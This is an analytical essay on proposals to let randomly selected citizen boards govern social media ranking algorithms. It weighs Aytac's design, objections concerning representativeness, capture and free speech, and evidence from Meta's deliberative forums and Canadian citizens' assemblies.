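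Gowder supports councils partly because subcontracted moderators who sat on them could tell the company what they know. Many of Facebook's moderators worked in the Philippines, yet the company was apparently surprised when Rodrigo Duterte used the platform there to menace opponents. The moderators worked for a subcontractor and had no way to pass information to headquarters. Himmelreich worries about the cost of councils, but Gowder replies that Facebook reportedly spent $13 billion on content moderation staff over five years, so paying a few thousand more people would add little.

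This plan falls short of Aytac's aims because it leaves most power over ranking with the companies. The global council could suggest changes to how a platform works, but Gowder recognizes that real control over product strategy might mean "effectively turning councils into the companies themselves". Gowder would welcome that as a possible end point, whereas Aytac's boards would control ranking from the start.

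### Users or citizens

In 2022, Aytac leaned toward having such a body represent users, partly because this avoided the need for a theory of how to represent everyone else. The 2024 article proposes that it represent all citizens, but would still let users have separate bodies for matters that mainly affect them, such as personal data.

The later choice is better because people who never open Facebook still live under governments that its users help elect. It is odd to make them sign up and accept a company's terms before they can object to its power. Gowder includes nonusers for a similar reason, and because they may notice harms that users miss.

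Facebook's experiment with user democracy is not encouraging either. From 2009 it let users vote on its rules, but the results bound the company only if 30% of users took part. Gowder reports that turnout in the first vote was below 1%. In 2012 Facebook asked users whether to abolish the votes. The vast majority of voters wanted to keep them, but turnout again fell short of 30%, so Facebook abolished them anyway. The threshold was unrealistically high, but the episode also shows that one user among hundreds of millions has little reason to study a policy document. Random selection helps by giving a few people a real say and enough time to prepare.

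### A democratic purpose for the company

A citizen board inside a profit-seeking company would have a different job from the company's directors, who are legally bound to make money for shareholders under the doctrine of shareholder primacy. In 2024 Aytac replied that legal scholars disagree about the doctrine, that courts do not always follow it, and that companies with so much influence on the public sphere could have their own legal category.

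The 2025 article goes further and proposes changing the goal of dominant social media companies, giving them a legal duty to create and maintain "a free, egalitarian, and democratic public sphere". Profit would matter only as a means to that end, and no amount of it could justify a serious loss of democratic quality. Directors could then favour a wider range of viewpoints over a more profitable feed without failing anyone they are supposed to serve.

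Aytac argues that platforms cannot avoid organizing public debate, because they would be useless without curation, and that institutions with public functions should have public purposes. Aytac adds that the state grants corporations privileges such as limited liability for the sake of some public benefit, and may revise the terms.

Aytac objects to a rule that would let companies seek profit as long as democratic quality stays above some minimum, because nobody can measure that quality well enough to set the minimum. It is also much easier to argue that a policy is compatible with democracy than that democracy requires it, so such a rule would leave more room for self-serving arguments. And a company that only had to meet a minimum would have no reason to invent anything better.

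The argument for shareholder primacy usually depends on risk. Workers and suppliers have contracts that fix what they receive, while shareholders get whatever is left, so shareholders have the best reason to watch the directors. Aytac applies the same reasoning to citizens. If a company's purpose is a democratic public sphere, citizens bear the main risk of failure. They have no financial reward to compensate them, and no contract could specify what counts as protection from manipulation. Aytac concludes that citizens should have special powers, such as the exclusive right to sue directors who depart from the purpose, or the right to appoint more directors than any other group does.

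The reversal is clever, and it shows that the argument from risk does not always favour shareholders. But citizens resemble shareholders only in part. A large shareholder watches a company closely because it has a lot of money at stake. Each citizen's stake in better public debate is hard to see and shared with millions of others, so most citizens have little incentive to watch anyone. A few could be randomly selected and paid to do it, but they would then be acting from duty and for pay, much as a regulator does.

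Aytac also argues that internal reform would last longer than regulation. Scandals and crises briefly allow governments to defy business lobbies and pass new rules. Afterwards, the rules stay the same while technology and tactics change, so they gradually stop working, a process political scientists call policy drift. A company with a new purpose and new decision-makers would keep adapting without new laws.

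This is an advantage over detailed rules, though a legislature could repeal the purpose, and directors could slowly reinterpret such a broad goal. Funding is another problem, because Aytac expects these companies to leave shareholder capitalism and rely more on credit, perhaps with subsidized interest rates. A government could threaten to withdraw the subsidy, which would give politicians some of the influence that Aytac wants to deny them. Aytac also cites a study finding that credit markets encourage incremental innovation but hinder more substantive innovation. That is hard to reconcile with the hope that a democratic purpose would lead companies to invent better forms of public debate.

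### When citizens think like consumers

In the 2025 article, Aytac concedes that there is "no guarantee" that citizen representatives will act as citizens, since people are also consumers and party supporters. This matters for the 2024 proposal because representatives might prefer a more enjoyable feed to one that serves democracy better.

In 2024 Aytac was more hopeful that people making policy for everyone might choose less personalized algorithms than the ones they use themselves, just as smokers sometimes support smoking bans. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how they will behave. The later article proposes a legal purpose to guide them, along with rules for deliberation and possibly court review.

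By this later standard, the boards proposed in 2024 are incomplete. They would have to explain how an algorithm affects democratic communication, but they would not have to put democracy ahead of enjoyment. Adding the purpose would help, but judges might then have to check whether citizens had put consumer preferences first. That would come close to deciding whether a board's choices were good for democracy, which Aytac deliberately kept courts from doing in the 2024 article. The line would be hard to draw, because Aytac also wants the purpose to leave room for art, subcultures and other uses of social media that have little to do with politics, and a member who votes for a more entertaining feed may be defending one of those uses.

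A narrower purpose than Aytac's would give platforms clearer guidance. In *The democratic purpose of social media*, Patberg argues that platforms should empower civil society against state institutions. Suppose a platform must choose between tools that help people organize protests and tools that show a government what users think. Patberg's purpose favours the first, while Aytac's could support either. Aytac keeps the purpose broad because a narrow one might exclude some groups' legitimate ideas of democracy.

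Patberg infers the purpose from what users seem to expect, citing the sense of loss after Elon Musk bought Twitter. This evidence is rather weak, since other users welcomed the change. Civil society also includes movements that would use greater power to silence their opponents, so a platform would still need some idea of equality to decide whom to empower. Patberg's institutional proposals are less radical than Aytac's. They favour public regulation that protects what already empowers civil society and makes it easier for people to build alternative platforms "from below". If such platforms attracted enough users, the case for putting citizens in charge of the existing ones would weaken, but network effects make it hard for new platforms to grow.

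## How Citizen Boards of Governance would work

Aytac would change each country's corporate law to place the boards inside the companies. Each country would have one board for each of the largest companies, or five by the article's market figures. An outside body would tend to react only after the damage was done, and a company could cite corporate secrecy to avoid explaining how its ranking works. Secrecy would be harder to invoke against an internal board.

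### Members, advisers and powers

Each board would have 51 citizens chosen by stratified random sampling, a lottery that sets aside seats for groups such as young people or users of the platform. Service would be voluntary and well paid, so that people who couldn't afford to serve for free could also take part. Members would serve for three years, with a third replaced each year, so the 17 newcomers could learn from longer-serving members instead of relying on experts.

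A committee of ten experts would train the members, answer their questions and make sure the lottery was honest. The experts might be software engineers, lawyers, ethicists or social scientists. Each of the country's ten largest parties would name one, which Aytac thinks would stop any single party from capturing the committee.

The board could oversee what the company's directors do about ranking, freeze an algorithm, veto a new one, modify an existing one or commission a replacement. It would have to explain at public hearings why the algorithm in question has more than a negligible effect on democratic communication. Administrative courts would hear disputes between boards and companies, and constitutional courts would hear complaints about discrimination or free speech. No court could overturn a board's decision merely because the judges thought it bad for democracy. Aytac deliberately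 leaves open how members would debate, since democratic theorists disagree about whether participants should seek consensus.

### An example: a feed that rewards hostility

Suppose campaigners suspect that a platform's feed favours hostile posts about political opponents. The case is invented, but the steps are Aytac's.

Each term, the board would have to hold a public hearing on its agenda. The campaigners could get a place at the hearing by collecting enough signatures, and the board could invite others on the experts' advice. The members would have to relate their agenda to what they heard, but they would not have to adopt the campaigners' complaint.

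If the board members took up an issue, they could call adversarial proceedings, in which opposing experts challenge each other's claims. The company's engineers might argue that predicting what people will click on is a purely technical matter. Researchers on the other side could ask why the system should predict clicks instead of what users are later glad to have seen. They might cite the experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues showed users fewer hostile posts, and the engineers could answer that it did not test the company's own algorithm. The members couldn't check the code, but they could see which side was able to answer the other's points. This test is useful but imperfect, because a company can pay for experts who argue well.

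The board could then freeze the algorithm. But a feed has to put posts in some order, and the article does not specify what would replace a frozen algorithm. Showing the newest posts first is the obvious choice, but in Meta's 2020 experiment this reduced uncivil content and increased content from untrustworthy sources, so a freeze would have its own drawbacks.

For a lasting solution, the board would describe the results it wanted and invite bids under ordinary public procurement law. A university, a research institute or a team from the company could win the contract. The company and the public would share the cost, and the company's directors would have a legal duty to cooperate.

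The members would judge the new algorithm by its results. They might require the number of hostile posts among the first 100 a user sees to fall by half, with no loss of news. They could also check for discrimination without reading code, for example by finding that the new system wrongly demoted 2% of harmless posts by one ethnic group and 6% of those by another.

Finally, the company might sue, arguing that the board had not shown any connection with democratic communication. Users whose posts had dropped in the ranking might complain that the board had restricted their speech. If the board won both cases, the new algorithm would stay, even if the judges preferred the old one. This could easily take more than a year, and by then a third of the members who began the process would have left. The article also leaves open whether the freeze would stay in force during the lawsuit. If it didn't,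 a company could gain simply by delaying.

### How well 51 people represent a country

Aytac admits that 51 members are "far from ideal" for representing a population, but thinks a larger board would be hard to coordinate. The article gives no figures for the sampling error, though they are easy to calculate for a simple random sample.

If half the population holds some view, the share of members who hold it on a randomly selected board of 51 could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%, because the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 51), or about 14 percentage points. The chance that the board has no member from a group that forms 5% of the population is 0.95⁵¹, or about 7%.

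| | One board of 51 | Five boards together (255) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error at 95% confidence | ±14 points | ±6 points |
| Chance that a 5% group has no member | 7% | Less than 0.001% |

These errors matter more for a board that decides than for one that advises. If 45% of the public favoured a change to a feed, those in favour would still have a majority on roughly one board in four.

Aytac suggests that the sample improves when all five boards are considered together. That is true of the 255 people as a group, but each board makes its own decisions, so the 51 people on Facebook's board do not make YouTube's board more representative. The chance that at least one of the five boards has nobody from the 5% group is about 32%.

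Stratification solves part of this problem, because organizers can reserve two or three of the 51 seats for the 5% group. But this makes a board's opinions more representative only if opinions differ between the groups with reserved seats. Suppose 70% of people under 45 and 30% of older people favour a change, and each group makes up half the population. Even with this large gap, reserving seats in proportion reduces the margin of error only from about 14 points to about 13, because people of the same age still disagree.

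Organizers also have to choose which traits to balance. For a Canadian assembly on online harms, they balanced gender, region, age, language and Indigenous communities but not income, education or ethnicity, according to Johnson and MacLeod (2026), in *That Time When 42 Random Canadians Tried to Fix the Internet*. (An essay by MacLeod in Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, does list ethnicity and socioeconomic background among the quotas for the series of assemblies to which it belonged.)

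Refusals can also make a randomly selected group less representative. The team behind the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a Swiss project, obtained 7,000 random addresses, received 734 survey responses and ended with an assembly of 40. Quotas can make up for a shortage of young volunteers, but those who volunteer may still differ from young people who don't. Good pay would help reduce refusals for Aytac's boards, though serving for three years is a much bigger commitment than a few weekends.

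### Expertise, opacity and accountability

Members who can't build an algorithm might end up approving whatever the experts put before them. Aytac replies that they can judge the results without following the technical work, much as a town council can tell whether a new timetable has made the buses more punctual. This is right if someone independent measures the results. A team that knows its target may meet it without achieving its purpose, for example by demoting posts that contain insults while sarcasm spreads. The board would need money and data to run its own tests.

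Some algorithms are so complex that even their designers can't explain why they rank one post above another. Aytac points out that this makes ranking hard for anyone to govern, including the company's own directors, so it isn't an objection to citizen boards in particular. A board could also ban algorithms above a certain level of complexity and accept somewhat worse predictions. This reply is convincing, especially since nobody has to understand a feed's inner workings to run an experiment on it. A board with power over the company could order it to show two versions to random groups of users and compare the results.

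The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a more basic objection. Voters can't remove people who hold power through a lottery the way they can remove politicians. According to an abstract quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020), she thinks that the general use of mini-publics to shape policy would "diminish rather than increase" the legitimacy of the whole system. Everyone outside the mini-public would have to defer to conclusions they had no part in reaching. Saying that the members resemble the public doesn't help much. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) compares the idea that they are "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader can embody the people.

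Aytac answers that the boards would take power from company executives, whom voters can't remove either, rather than from elected politicians. The boards would also be more open than executives, because they would have to hold hearings and explain themselves, and they would make politics more equal by reducing corporate influence.

This answer is good if the alternative is leaving the executives in charge. It is weaker if the alternative is a law on ranking, because parliament would be giving a board power that parliament could have used itself. Aytac then has to rely on the argument that politicians have a conflict of interest. Voters would still have some indirect control over the boards, because parliament could abolish them. But Lafont's objection would be stronger if the boards grew into the network that Aytac hopes for.

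### Pressure on the members

Aytac gives two reasons, both from Bagg, to expect that organized interests would find the boards hard to capture. Money can't influence a lottery the way it influences an election, and members who can't seek re-election have no career to protect.

The first reason applies only until the names are drawn. After that, a company would know which 51 people control its ranking and have three years to get to know them. Presumably, 26 of them would be enough to win a vote. In a summary of *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), Bagg mentions that technology companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one California ballot initiative. Even $200 million would come to almost $4 million per board member. Bribery is a crime, but hinting at a well-paid job after a member's term usually isn't. Members also have careers outside politics to protect.

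Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, note that critics of sortition have usually worried about competence. For these boards, corruption seems the greater danger. Aytac's article includes rules against corruption in awarding contracts but hardly any for the board members themselves. A law could ban gifts, require members to disclose meetings, and bar them from working for the company for several years after they leave the board. Secret votes would make it harder for a company to check whether a bribe had worked, but also harder for the public to see how each member voted. Replacing a third of the board each year would help a little, because a company would have to keep winning over new members.

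Companies could also influence the boards through the hearings. *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* notes that industry has largely taken over procedures meant to give the public a say in regulation. If groups need signatures to send a representative, companies can pay for friendly groups to collect them.

The expert committee has a different weakness. Its members owe their places to political parties, which are among the elites that the no-elite-control standard is meant to keep out. These experts would train the citizens, recommend speakers for the hearings and supervise the lottery. The ten rival parties would watch one another closely, except where their interests agree, such as on the visibility of campaign posts or of stories about party funding. Equal seats would also produce odd results in the United States, where the Republicans and the Democrats would have one expert each and parties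 that most voters have never heard of would have several between them.

A statistical office could easily run the lottery instead of the committee. The EPFL AI Center reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied the random addresses for the Swiss project. Training is harder to keep free of politics, because whoever chooses the reading list has some influence over the conclusions.

### Conflicting orders and free speech

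The boards would be national, but the platforms operate across borders. If a German board wanted fewer hostile posts and a French board wanted the newest posts first, the company could use a different ranking in each country, since it usually knows where its users are. But conflicts would arise over things the countries share. One board might order the company to retrain a model with data on foreign users, while another forbade it to hand over the data. A German politician's posts might also reach Austrians under rules Austrians had no part in making.

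Cost is a problem for smaller countries. Five boards would need 255 citizens and, if each had its own committee, 50 experts, whether the country had 300 million people or 300,000. Neighbouring countries could share a board, but its members would then represent several publics with different political disputes. An authoritarian government might also demand its own citizen board and rig the lottery to select people it favoured.

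Free speech may be the greatest legal obstacle, at least in the United States, where most of these companies are based. Aytac's proposal allows complaints that a board has restricted speech, but a company could claim that ranking is its own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that selecting and ordering posts by a platform's own standards is protected expression. It left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A board with legal power over ranking would probably count as part of the government under the First Amendment. An order to show the newest posts first would be easier to defend than an order to demote hostile ones, because it doesn't depend on what people say. European courts generally allow more regulation of speech if it is proportionate, so the proposal has a better chance there.

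A company that set up a citizens' body voluntarily would avoid this problem, since the First Amendment limits only governments. But it could then ignore or abolish the body.

### What real trials have found

The technologist Aviv Ovadya proposed such a voluntary body in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*. In its main example, an independent organization would select about 100 people to decide what political advertisements Facebook should allow in the United States. They would learn about the issue, hear from interested parties and vote within about three months. Facebook would promise in advance to follow any recommendation with more than 70% support, or at least to explain publicly why it had rejected one with more than 50%.

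No company has made the stronger promise in any of the trials below. Meta has run Community Forums since 2022, and Canada held three citizens' assemblies on online speech.

| Process | Participants | Design | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's climate pilot, 2022 | 257 Facebook users in five countries | Briefings, discussion and a vote over three days | No |
| Meta's metaverse forum, 2022 | More than 6,300 social media users in 32 countries | A weekend of small groups, with surveys before and after | No |
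| Canadian assemblies, 2020–2022 | 90 residents | Three assemblies that heard experts and made recommendations | No |
| Ovadya's assembly (proposed) | About 100 | Several weekends of learning and discussion | If the company promises |
| Aytac's boards (proposed) | 51 each | Three-year terms | Yes, by law |

The climate pilot is the most relevant because it included a question about ranking. Meta asked what it should do about posts on climate change that mislead people without making a claim that fact-checkers could refute. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the pilot, reported that all three assemblies preferred to give users more information. Participants generally opposed ranking such posts lower because they thought it would reduce discussion. This is a reason to doubt that a citizen board would demote hostile posts.

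At first Meta would not reveal what the groups had decided and said only that its staff were considering the results, according to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*. Meta later told the consultancy that it had used the lessons in several efforts to inform users, including a tool for finding reliable facts about climate change. Some of these efforts were already under way, so it is hard to tell what the pilot changed.

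The metaverse forum was about bullying in virtual reality and had a control group that answered the same questions without deliberating. Participants' scores on a factual knowledge test rose by about ten points. Support for making spaces with repeated bullying less visible rose from 53% to 63%, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Only 43% wanted to remove those spaces.

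If the survey answers had been votes, Ovadya's thresholds would have required Meta to warn users who entered such spaces (85%) and make the spaces' creators take a course in moderation (78%). Meta could have refused to make the spaces less visible, but only if it publicly explained why. Instead, Meta decided for itself what to do. It says the forum played a direct role in one new feature, automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds. Its more recent forums have mostly been about AI products. One in November 2025 asked 503 people in India and the United States how AI agents should be used.

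The Canadian assemblies advised a government instead of a company. The last of the three unanimously endorsed 43 recommendations, according to Barry and colleagues. Johnson and MacLeod, who helped organize the assemblies, write that a 2024 bill on online harms drew heavily on this work. The bill died when Parliament shut down in January 2025. Fauzia Bajwa, a software developer who took part, said, "We're just 42 people. We're not going to tip the balance." She did not expect governments to act unless voters demanded it too.

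A Paris assembly came closer to real power, though on a different subject. Randomly selected citizens worked with politicians and officials to turn 43 ideas into 20 measures, then wrote a bill on homelessness that the city council passed in July 2024. The elected council still had the final vote.

These trials are good evidence that ordinary people can learn about platform policy and disagree about it politely, but much weaker evidence that Aytac's boards would work. In Meta's forums, the companies chose the questions, participants served for only a few days, and nobody had much reason to lobby them because Meta could ignore their advice.

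The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han doubt that sortition should be so central to democratic reform. They think its supporters imagine disinterested individuals who reason their way to agreement, whereas real people take part in politics as members of groups with interests. Because parties, unions and movements last for years, their members accept a defeat in the expectation of another chance to win, and they learn to bargain with opponents they will meet again. A randomly selected group has no such past or future. Farrell and Han give the example of an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, which doctors, patients and donors' families argued over for a decade before they reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

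Aytac's design avoids some of this criticism, because organized groups would fight over the agenda in the hearings and the boards would be permanent. But the kidney algorithm lasted partly because the people affected by it had negotiated it themselves. Groups that speak at a hearing have not agreed to anything, and they have no particular reason to defend the board when a company or a government attacks it. The board's members could not defend it for long either, since they would all leave within three years.
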